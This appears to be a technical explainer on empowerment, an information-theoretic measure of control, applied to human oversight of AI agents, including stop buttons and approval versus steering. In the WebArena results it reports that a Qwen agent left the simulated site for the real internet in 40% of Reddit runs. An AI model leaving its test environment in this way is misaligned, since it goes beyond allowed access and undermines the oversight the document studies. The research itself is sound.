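# Empowerment: measuring human control as channel capacity from actions to future states

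## What empowerment measures

Empowerment uses information theory to measure an agent's control over its world. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry into a later state of that world. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions make no difference, and it grows with the number of different futures the agent could reliably bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and a companion paper, *Empowerment*.

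They had animals and simple robots in mind. Twelve years later, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot should also look after the empowerment of the people around it. Other groups have since trained assistants to increase people's empowerment.

### The original motive

The idea of empowerment came from a problem in biology. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and populations are small compared with the number of ways an animal could behave, so selection through death can guide the evolution of behaviour only weakly. Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that individuals follow another signal that is available at every moment, depends only on their immediate surroundings and has the same form for every species.

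Klyubin and colleagues drew the rule "everything else being equal, keep your options open" from several examples. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, high rank in the group gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money opens more activities to a person. Each of these is too specific to serve as a general measure, but they all increase the options available. Players of the board game Othello similarly noticed the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

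*Empowerment*, a later survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), illustrates the intuition with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they don't form this preference by simulating their lives with and without it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) connects empowerment to Martin Seligman's work in psychology on learned helplessness, which holds that people suffer when their actions seem to have random effects or none.

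In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues distinguished the hypotheses behind empowerment research. One is that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and another is that evolution tends to increase it. The hypothesis that matters most for AI is that a machine driven by empowerment will do things that turn out to be useful for many later goals. They considered none of these settled. Researchers still use the idea. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses the measure to prepare an agent before it has a task, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn to seek out states from which they could strongly influence the future.

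Counting available moves, as in Othello, is only a rough measure of empowerment, because different moves can have the same result and a single move can have several possible results. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used information theory to account for both possibilities.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) measures information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A relay with two positions stores one bit. Each additional relay doubles the number of joint positions and adds one bit, so the logarithm has base 2.

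Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If a person presses each of the four buttons on a panel equally often, the entropy of the press is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the person always presses the same button, the entropy is zero.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another:

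$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The second term is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. Suppose three of the four buttons turn a lamp red and the fourth turns it green. If all buttons are equally likely, the lamp is red three times in four, so its colour has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Someone who knows which button was pressed knows the colour, so the second term is zero and the mutual information between press and lamp is 0.81 bits. Seeing the colour likewise removes, on average, 0.81 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the button.

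Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

If the person presses the green button half of the time instead of pressing at random, the two colours become equally likely and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. No pattern of pressing achieves more, because the lamp has only two colours. The capacity is therefore 1 bit, even if the person never touches the panel.

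Mutual information is also a weak measure of control because it is symmetric. Umbrellas and wet pavements share information because rain brings out both, but opening an umbrella on a dry day doesn't wet the pavement. Computing a capacity for an actuator requires full control over the input. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, setting the action and then observing what follows, which rules out any common cause.

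### The loop as a channel

An agent reads its sensor, acts, and changes the world, and the next reading reflects the change. Klyubin and colleagues describe this loop with a sensor reading $S_t$, an action $A_t$ and the rest of the system $R_t$, where $t$ counts time steps. The next state $R_{t+1}$ depends on $R_t$ and $A_t$ and produces the next reading $S_{t+1}$.

They then treated the loop as a communication channel from the agent to its own future sensor. The message is a sequence of actions, and the received signal is the sensor reading after the last action. Normally the sensor influences which actions the agent chooses, but for the measurement they cut that link and let the agent pick any sequence. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body.

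Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. For an agent that starts in situation $r$,

$$\mathcal{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;\, S_{t+n} \mid R_t = r), \qquad A = (A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$$

The number $n$ is the horizon, the number of steps after which one reads off the result. $A$ is the whole sequence of $n$ actions, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading at the end. The distribution $p(a)$ gives the probability of choosing each possible sequence $a$, and the maximum runs over all such distributions. Written out, the mutual information is

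$$I = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a,r)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a',r)}$$

Here $p(s \mid a,r)$, the only part of the formula that describes the world, is the probability of ending with reading $s$ after sequence $a$. The fraction compares how likely a reading is after one sequence with how likely it is overall. If the choice of sequence makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the empowerment is also 0.

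In this version, the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance and cannot adjust them in response to what it observes, though later versions allow this. Influence can also be measured in the other direction, from the environment to the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the extent to which its observations can influence it, and prove that this equals the empowerment of its environment.

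### Counting reachable states

When every action sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula collapses to a count. Someone who knows the actions then knows the result, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information equals $H(S)$, the entropy of the final reading. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent can arrange that by spreading its choices evenly over the reachable outcomes, so with $N$ distinguishable reachable states

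$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2 N$$

In the standard illustration, an agent on a square grid senses its own position and can stay put or step to any of four neighbouring cells. Away from the walls, it can reach five cells in one step. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it was, so it can reach only three.

| Situation | Steps | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
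| Dead end in a maze | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Corner of an open grid | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Open grid | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Open grid | 2 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Open grid | 5 | 61 | 5.93 |

In an open grid, an agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells within $n$ steps. The number of action sequences grows much faster, but many sequences end in the same cell. Two steps allow 25 sequences but only 13 distinct endpoints, and only the endpoints count toward empowerment. For example, stepping north and then south has the same result as staying put twice. Each additional bit of empowerment means twice as many reachable states, so the same gain in bits represents a larger increase in reachable states when empowerment is already high.

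Klyubin and colleagues mapped these values over a maze of ten by ten cells. With a horizon of ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the maximum corresponds to being able to reach 85 of the 100 cells. Cells with high values tended to have a short average distance to all the others, although the program was given no information about distances or centrality.

All of this assumes that actions never misfire. With noise a plain count no longer works, and one has to compute the maximum properly.

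### What the agent could do

Empowerment is a property of an agent's situation, not of its behavior. In the middle of the open grid, an agent has 2.32 bits of empowerment at a horizon of one step, whether it moves constantly or never moves. Shannon made the same distinction for telegraphs. A teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of five bits per symbol, whether or not anyone sends messages that use that capacity.

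The mutual information between an agent's actions and its position can be far below the capacity. Over two steps in the open, it is zero for an agent that always walks north, because its actions never vary. For an agent that picks each move at random, it is 3.54 bits, a little below the capacity of 3.70 bits because random moves lead back to the starting cell too often. Reaching capacity requires a distribution over actions that makes all 13 endpoints equally likely. That distribution is used only for the calculation, and even an agent built to seek empowerment would not act on it.

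In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish "being in control" from "actively exerting control". A hiker on a summit is in control because they could take any of many trails, and they exert control by choosing different trails and walking down them. The paper uses "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves, and "potential empowerment" for the channel capacity. "Empowerment" on its own means potential empowerment.

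Empowerment measures an agent's potential, so calculating it requires a model of what would have followed from actions the agent never took. A log of the agent's behavior doesn't contain this information.

### No goal in the formula

The equation for empowerment has no variable for what the agent wants, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A reachable cell with food in it and a reachable cell with a thorn bush each count as one state.

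Danger affects empowerment only by removing options. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by giving all of a dead agent's actions the same effect, which reduces its empowerment to zero. An agent that maximises empowerment will then avoid being eaten without being told to value its life.

The same indifference has stranger results. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state that offers few options, even if its designer wants it to. This is tolerable for a general drive that operates when there is nothing in particular to do, but it is more serious once the agent has goals of its own.

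### Which differences count

An agent with a hundred different actions has no empowerment if it perceives the same result every time. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this by placing a box on the open grid and computing empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, the agent could reach 61 cells, which gave an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Near an immovable box, empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits because the box blocked some paths.

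A box that the agent could push instead raised empowerment, provided that the sensor reported the box's position. The agent could still reach only 61 cells, but it could now arrive at the same cell with the box in different places. Empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits next to the box, equivalent to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. When the sensor reading left out the box, empowerment fell back to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the world and what the agent could do in it were the same.

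So somebody has to choose the variable in which influence must show up, and no choice is neutral. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling of the moving hand counts too. Their solution was to measure influence through the agent's own sensors. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment on their definition.

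Recent work often makes it a adjustable setting which parts of the future state count. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) give each agent a "sensor" in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. The sensor picks out the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, or it can pass on the whole state.

### When the agent is a person

To measure how much control a person has, researchers usually replace the person's sensor reading with the state of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this version for a human who shares an environment with a robot. As Salge and colleagues observed in 2014, empowerment then measures the agent's causal influence on the whole world, rather than only on the part the agent can perceive.

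Empowerment can also count options that the person does not know about. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that must move in one of four directions. An observer who knows the agent's position calculates its empowerment as 2 bits. If the agent has no idea where it is, it cannot predict the position that any move will produce, so its empowerment calculated from its own knowledge is zero. Similarly, a calculation from the outside includes a legal right or a setting buried in a menu even if the person has never heard of it.

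In a model of a person, the modeller chooses which variables make up the state of the world, whereas an animal's body fixes what it can sense. A model that records which hand turned the page will assign the reader more bits of empowerment than one that records only the page. Figures from two models with different state descriptions are therefore not comparable, even if both describe the same person in the same room.

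Finally, other agents become part of the channel. In the model of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the next state depends on the human's action $a_h$ and the robot's action $a_r$ together. To obtain the human's channel they hold the robot's policy $\pi_r$ fixed, meaning its probabilities of acting one way or another in each state, and average over what it does:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

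Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the next state, and $P$ describes how the world responds to both actions. A person in the corner of the grid can reach three cells and so has 1.58 bits of empowerment. If a robot stays in one of the two neighbouring cells, the person can reach only two cells and has 1 bit. If the robot moves away, the person has 1.58 bits again. The robot's behaviour causes these changes, while the person's body, knowledge and wishes stay the same.

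## How empowerment is calculated

Whoever calculates empowerment must first decide how many steps ahead to look, what to record about the later state and in how much detail, and whether the agent may react to events along the way, because the definition leaves these choices open. They then choose an algorithm, mostly based on the size of the system.

### Horizon and resolution

Empowerment calculated over a short horizon can miss confinement entirely, because it depends only on the agent's immediate surroundings. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a locked room three cells wide can reach five cells and has 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as in an open field. With a horizon of five steps, the agent can reach only nine cells in the room, or 3.17 bits, compared with 61 cells in the field, or 5.93 bits.

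A very long horizon can make empowerment the same in every state. In a connected maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere, whether it starts at a dead end or a junction. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one position to another. A sensor that records every past action has the same effect, because each action sequence then counts as a separate outcome.

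In systems that can crash, too long a horizon may reduce empowerment to zero. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) developed a version of empowerment for robots that have to avoid obstacles. They warn that with a long horizon every sampled path may end in a collision, and they set the horizon to the time the vehicle needs to stop from its top speed.

When the state is continuous, a program has to divide it into bins before it can count states, and the size of the bins affects the result. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3 and 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it appears to have 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 both moves round back to 1, so it appears to have none. The line is the same everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding. Finer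 bins reduce this artefact but need far more data. If most bins hold a single sample, every action seems to have its own outcome, and the estimate rises to the logarithm of the number of actions wherever the agent is.

### Fixed plans and reactions

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had the agent choose its whole action sequence in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. In a closed-loop version, the agent chooses each action after observing the results of the earlier ones. Information then also flows from results to actions, so mutual information no longer measures only the agent's influence. For example, if a bystander watches ten fair coin tosses and calls out each result, the calls and the tosses share 10 bits of mutual information, although the bystander has no influence on the coin.

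Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this error. For actions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ and the observations $O_1, \ldots, O_n$ that follow them, Abel and colleagues write it as

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. For the bystander, every term is zero. By a conservation law, the mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations back to actions. Mutual information therefore overstates the agent's influence by the second quantity, which measures how much the agent reacts to what it observes.

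Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum directed information over all the ways an agent can react to its observations. His version counts every observation, whereas the original counts only the last one. It also requires the action and observation sequences to have the same length and to start at the first time step. Abel and colleagues generalised it to arbitrary windows, so it can measure how much actions in the morning influence observations in the evening. Their formula holds everything before the window fixed so that the effects of earlier events aren't counted as the agent's influence.

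Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, took another route and kept the focus on the final state:

$$\mathcal{E}_{PR}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, I(S_{T+1};\, S_{1:T}, A_{0:T} \mid s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $S_{T+1}$ is the final reading, and the maximum is over policies $\pi$ that choose each action based on all earlier actions and readings.

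The "Windy Bridge" test compares empowerment with and without feedback. The bridge is a narrow path between two areas of a grid, with fatal squares on either side, and at each step the wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring cell. An agent with a fixed plan can't correct for a gust, so its open-loop empowerment drops toward the middle of the bridge even though a large open area lies beyond. With feedback, empowerment rises steadily toward the far side. The two measures are equal when there is no wind, and the gap grows as the wind gets stronger. An agent that seeks empowerment crosses the bridge only if the calculation includes feedback, although Salge and colleagues had expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios.

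Process empowerment is a flawed measure of human control because its formula includes the intermediate readings alongside the actions, so the result reflects more than the actions' influence. Suppose a coin lands at the first step and then stays where it is, and the agent can't touch it. The first reading predicts the last one perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent controls nothing and the directed information from its actions is zero. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity includes the effects of noise. They sketch a purer version that averages out the intermediate readings, but they have no ready algorithm for computing it.

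### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For small discrete systems with uncertain outcomes, the standard method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut each published in 1972. It starts from any distribution that gives every action some probability, usually an even one, and then repeats two steps. The first gives each action $a$ a score that measures how far its outcomes differ from the overall pattern of outcomes:

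$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \ln \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a')}$$

The second step shifts probability toward the actions with high scores:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{d(a)}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,e^{d(a')}}$$

The average score under the current distribution is the mutual information in nats. Dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits.

Consider a machine with a "stop" button and a "continue" button. "Continue" always lets the machine run. "Stop" halts it 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If a person presses each button half of the time, the machine halts in 40% of cases and runs on in 60%. The scores are

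$$d(\text{stop}) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} = 0.335, \qquad d(\text{continue}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.6} = 0.511$$

or 0.48 and 0.74 bits. "Continue" scores higher because its result is certain. Multiplying each probability by $e^{d}$ gives 0.699 for "stop" and 0.833 for "continue", and rescaling these to add up to one leaves "stop" with 45.6%. Further rounds change less and less:

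| Round | Share of "stop" | Score of "stop" (bits) | Score of "continue" (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 45.6% | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.617 |
| 2 | 44.2% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 43.8% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.618 |
| Limit | 43.6% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.618 |

The algorithm converges when both actions have the same score, because shifting probability between them can no longer raise the average. The capacity is about 0.62 bits, reached when "stop" is sent about 44% of the time. A perfect button would provide 1 bit, and one that works half the time would provide 0.32 bits. A 20% failure rate reduces the capacity by 38% because, when the machine keeps running, its behaviour doesn't show whether anyone tried to stop it.

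The capacity also depends on the horizon. Suppose the person can press twice before anyone reads the result, the two attempts fail independently, and a halted machine stays halted. Both presses then fail only 4% of the time, and the capacity rises to 0.88 bits with the same hardware.

Blahut–Arimoto requires the outcome probabilities of every action sequence. With five actions and ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences. Tiomkin and colleagues adapted the algorithm for process empowerment by updating a separate policy for each time step, but the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut called impoverished empowerment, which keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their endpoints. Even so, the method is practical only for grids and small puzzles.

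### Continuous systems and the need for noise

A motor or joystick has infinitely many settings. Without noise, its capacity would be infinite, because someone could encode a message of any length in the decimal digits of the setting and read it back from the result. A computer simulation has a finite version of this problem because it has no natural noise level. Each action sequence produces a slightly different result, so the empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of sequences.

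Noise makes neighbouring results overlap, so that only actions some distance apart remain distinguishable. A limit on the strength of the actions is also necessary, since the agent could otherwise space them so widely that the noise would not matter. For a single control with gain $g$ and Gaussian noise of variance $N$, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g^2 P}{N}\right)$$

where the power $P$ is the largest permitted average of the squared action. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, halving the typical size of the noise adds almost one bit. A figure for a continuous system therefore means little unless its noise level and power limit accompany it.

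No general formula exists for the capacity of a nonlinear continuous system, so researchers approximate it with a linear one. Shah and colleagues first work out what the system would do if the agent did nothing. They then calculate how much a small change to each action would shift the final state, assume that the probing actions follow a Gaussian distribution, and add Gaussian noise to the sensor. A standard matrix decomposition turns the result into separate channels. With the noise scaled to variance 1 and $\sigma_i$ as the gain of channel $i$,

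$$\mathcal{E} \approx \max_{P_1, P_2, \ldots} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P$$

A procedure called water-filling then finds the best way to divide the power among the channels. It gives power to the strongest channel until extra power would add as much capacity in another channel, then splits further power equally between them. For example, if two channels have gains of 1 and ½, the stronger one gets the first 3 units of power and the two share the rest equally. With 2 units in total, all the power goes to the stronger channel and the capacity is 0.79 bits. With 9 units, the stronger channel gets 6, the weaker gets 3, and the capacity is 1.81 bits.

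Tiomkin and colleagues report that the computation needed for such linear approximations grows only in proportion to the number of time steps. However, the approximations rest on assumptions that can affect even the ranking of states. Salge and colleagues computed the empowerment of a motorised pendulum at different power limits. With a weak motor, the upright position had high values and the hanging position low ones. With a stronger motor, a ridge of high values appeared around the hanging position for some time steps, and a controller based on empowerment left the pendulum hanging there. A strong motor can move the pendulum from the bottom to every relevant position, so careful balancing adds less. The limit on the average squared action is also a mathematical convenience, since real motors have a fixed maximum. Linearisation also smooths out sudden changes in what an agent can do, such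 as when a pushable box comes within reach.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects empowerment to a system's sensitivity, or how much a small change now alters its later course. An upright pendulum is highly sensitive because a slight push determines which way it falls.

Other methods replace different parts of the calculation. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, modelled the dynamics with neural networks that output a mean and a variance, and passed the spread of the actions through the network instead of sampling them. On a simulated pendulum, their method also gave the highest value to the upright position. Daubt and Redder dropped the noise and defined empowerment as the logarithm of the volume an agent can reach without a collision. This is easy to picture, but the result is no longer a number of bits with a meaningful zero,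 because measuring the volume in centimetres instead of metres shifts every value by the same amount. States can still be compared. In their tests, a simulated drone got past its obstacle in 99% of runs at the most cautious setting when the measure was part of the training signal, compared with 82% without it.

### Learning an estimate from samples

When the state is a camera image or a page of text, nobody can write down the outcome probabilities or a useful gain matrix. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the side of the actions. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the outcome, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They trained a neural network, the decoder, to assign probabilities $q(a \mid s, s')$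 to the possible action sequences, given the starting state $s$ and the final state $s'$. Any such decoder provides a lower bound:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(A \mid s, S')\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over actions and outcomes. The bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones.

In the stop-button example, "stop" is sent 44% of the time, and if the machine keeps running, there is a 13% chance that "stop" was sent but failed. A decoder that assigns this probability recovers the full 0.62 bits. A decoder that correctly assigns "stop" a probability of 100% when the machine halts, but gives even odds when it keeps running, recovers only 0.34 bits. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor.

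The bound can be estimated from samples of actions and outcomes, without a model of the world. Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the decoder on these samples and shifting the distribution over actions toward sequences that the decoder can identify from their results. They also limit the entropy of that distribution, because in some continuous models the distribution would otherwise widen indefinitely. Another network learns to output the empowerment of a state directly, so later evaluations take little computation. In environments small enough for an exact calculation, agents that used the estimate behaved like agents that used the exact values.

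Contrastive estimation trains a network to match futures with the situations and actions that preceded them, instead of identifying the actions. The network receives a situation, an action, the future that followed, and several futures from other episodes, and learns to score the true future above the others. After enough training, the score approximates the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that future given the situation and action, divided by its overall probability. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues used this method with a pair of encoders to train assistants that increase people's influence on the future.

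### Measuring language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied contrastive estimation to agents that read and write text. Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment, the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;\, s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is a single action, and $s_*$ is the state after a random number of further steps, with near futures more likely than distant ones. The average is over the states the agent visits under its policy $\pi$.

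The same position can be described in text in many ways, and a simple count treats each phrasing as a new state. EELMA turns the text into vectors so that descriptions with the same meaning lie close together. It then trains one score that includes the action and another that leaves it out. Subtracting the second from the first shows how much the action changed the odds of the later observation. The errors in the two scores may not cancel, and some estimates are negative, though true mutual information cannot be.

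Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of two games where they could also compute effective empowerment by counting. One was a five-by-five grid with three arrangements of boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly computed values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical ordering. When a language model rephrased the observations, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

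In the same games, effective empowerment rose and fell with the agents' average reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents see up to three earlier steps increased it. Song and colleagues also used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute the maximum empowerment, and found that agents fell further short of it as the number of boxes or disks grew.

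The results on realistic tasks are less uniform. Tests in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, models from 2024 and 2025. Effective empowerment tracked reward closely on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of variation in the agents' behaviour had correlations of 0.16 or less.

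Two failures show how control can increase without becoming useful. On the Reddit tasks, 40% of Qwen's runs left the simulated site for the real internet, which increased the variety of pages it reached and inflated its empowerment estimate. The second failure occurred in τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. On the airline tasks, the estimates for three sizes of Qwen rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.74, as did their rewards. On the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7% of the time, the order of the estimates reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid tool calls, and each kind produced a different error message, so their actions influenced the next observation only by changing which error appeared.

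Song and colleagues also tested the measure as a monitor. They removed the automatic login from one site and hid a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid credentials averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid attempts, although the estimator was given no information that logging in was important. The difference came mainly from the password, since a valid username alone doesn't give access.

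### What effective empowerment leaves out

Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate than capacity because it requires only recorded behaviour, not a search over behaviours the agent never shows. It therefore depends on the agent's habits. If the supervisor of the machine with the unreliable button presses "stop" on one occasion in a hundred, the effective empowerment is 0.06 bits, about a tenth of the 0.62-bit capacity. A perfect button would raise the capacity to 1 bit but the effective empowerment to only 0.08 bits.

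The score is zero whenever the state fully determines the action, as with the agent that always walks north. A chess player who always makes the same move in a given position scores zero, even if every other legal move would lead to a different game. The agents in Song and colleagues' games had varying goals, which the estimator did not take as input, so an agent could act differently in the same state depending on its goal. With only one goal, an agent that always took the same action in a given state would have scored zero on the same boards.

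Later behaviour can also erase the effect of an action. A commuter who leaves home by either of two doors but always ends up at the same desk has no effective empowerment over where they are at noon, because their later steps cancel the first choice. The capacity over the whole journey would still count the other places they could have gone.

The drop from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid is an example of the same gap. Removing the instruction to reason changed how the agent behaved, but not the boxes or the legal moves. This sensitivity is useful for studying an agent's skill but is a defect when measuring what a person could still do. A supervisor who never presses "stop" has an effective empowerment of zero whether or not the button works, so it is hard to estimate from logs how much control a person retains.

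## Whether empowerment separates approval from steering

A person with approval control over an AI agent can only accept or reject what it proposes, while a person with steering control can choose in detail among many different outcomes. Similarly, a shareholder who votes on a merger has approval control, and the driver of a car has steering control.

Empowerment separates approval from steering for a single decision. Over a series of decisions the difference can disappear, because many approvals can carry as much information as one detailed choice. Empowerment also doesn't depend on how much a decision matters, so a high score can come from control over trivial things.

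### A single decision

An accept-or-reject decision has two possible values, so it gives a person at most 1 bit of empowerment. A choice among $k$ options that reliably lead to $k$ different outcomes gives $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 2 bits for four options and 10 bits for 1,024.

The decision carries 1 bit only if accepting and rejecting always have different results. If a company charges a customer's card whatever the customer answers, the decision carries 0 bits. If the charge still goes through half the time after a refusal, the decision carries 0.32 bits, the same as a stop button that works half the time.

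A similar condition applies to a menu, meaning the options a person sees and what each one does. A menu of 100 holiday packages that lead to only four hotels gives the customer 2 bits of control over where they sleep, the same as a menu that lists each hotel once.

The contrast between approval and steering resembles one that the philosopher of science James Woodward drew in 2010 between a radio's on–off switch and its tuning dial. The switch determines only whether there is sound, while the dial determines which of many stations plays, so Woodward calls the dial a more specific cause. He used the distinction to discuss biology, where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA acts rather like the switch and the DNA sequence like the dial.

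Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, quantified this idea in bits, as the mutual information between a cause and its effect when an experimenter sets the cause. They showed that the value depends on the probability assigned to each setting of the cause. Making all settings equally likely measures what the cause could do, while using the frequencies in a real population measures how much of the actual variation comes from that cause.

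If a radio has eight stations and each is treated as equally likely to be chosen, the dial has 3 bits while the radio is on. If the radio is on at random half of the time, the dial averages 1.5 bits and the switch has 1 bit. With four stations instead of eight, the dial also averages 1 bit. If the listener never changes the station, using the actual frequencies instead of equal probabilities gives the dial 0 bits.

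Empowerment uses the probability distribution over actions that gives the most information about future states, whereas effective empowerment uses the actual frequencies of the actions. On a radio where every setting has its own station, choosing each setting with equal probability gives the maximum.

The radio also shows how a yes-or-no decision can control much more than 1 bit. The dial has no effect while the radio is off, so switching the radio on raises the dial's capacity from 0 to 3 bits, although the switch's own capacity never exceeds 1 bit. Similarly, a board that approves or rejects an architect's appointment makes a 1-bit decision that also determines whether anyone can choose among the architect's designs.

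Bourrat (2019) argues in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that specificity can mean at least two different things, and that most information measures of it capture only one. Bourrat's alternative, variation of information, measures how far causes and effects are from matching one to one. It adds the uncertainty about the effect that remains once the cause is known to the uncertainty about the cause that remains once the effect is known. It is zero for the menu with four hotels and four entries, and 4.64 bits for the menu with 100 equally likely packages, 25 for each hotel. The two menus have the same capacity, although the longer one is more work to read.

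### Ten approvals in a row

A person with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps has at most $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state this limit for a person who can react to events along the way. Ten accept-or-reject decisions can therefore carry up to 10 bits, as much as one choice among 1,024 outcomes. In principle, a person can steer in detail through approvals alone, just as yes-or-no answers can identify an object in Twenty Questions.

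To reach that limit, each proposal has to split the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose an agent could build 1,024 versions of a website. It first proposes a dark background, which half of the versions have, so either answer leaves 512. Each later proposal does the same with the versions that remain. After ten answers one version is left, and the person's answers could have selected any of the 1,024.

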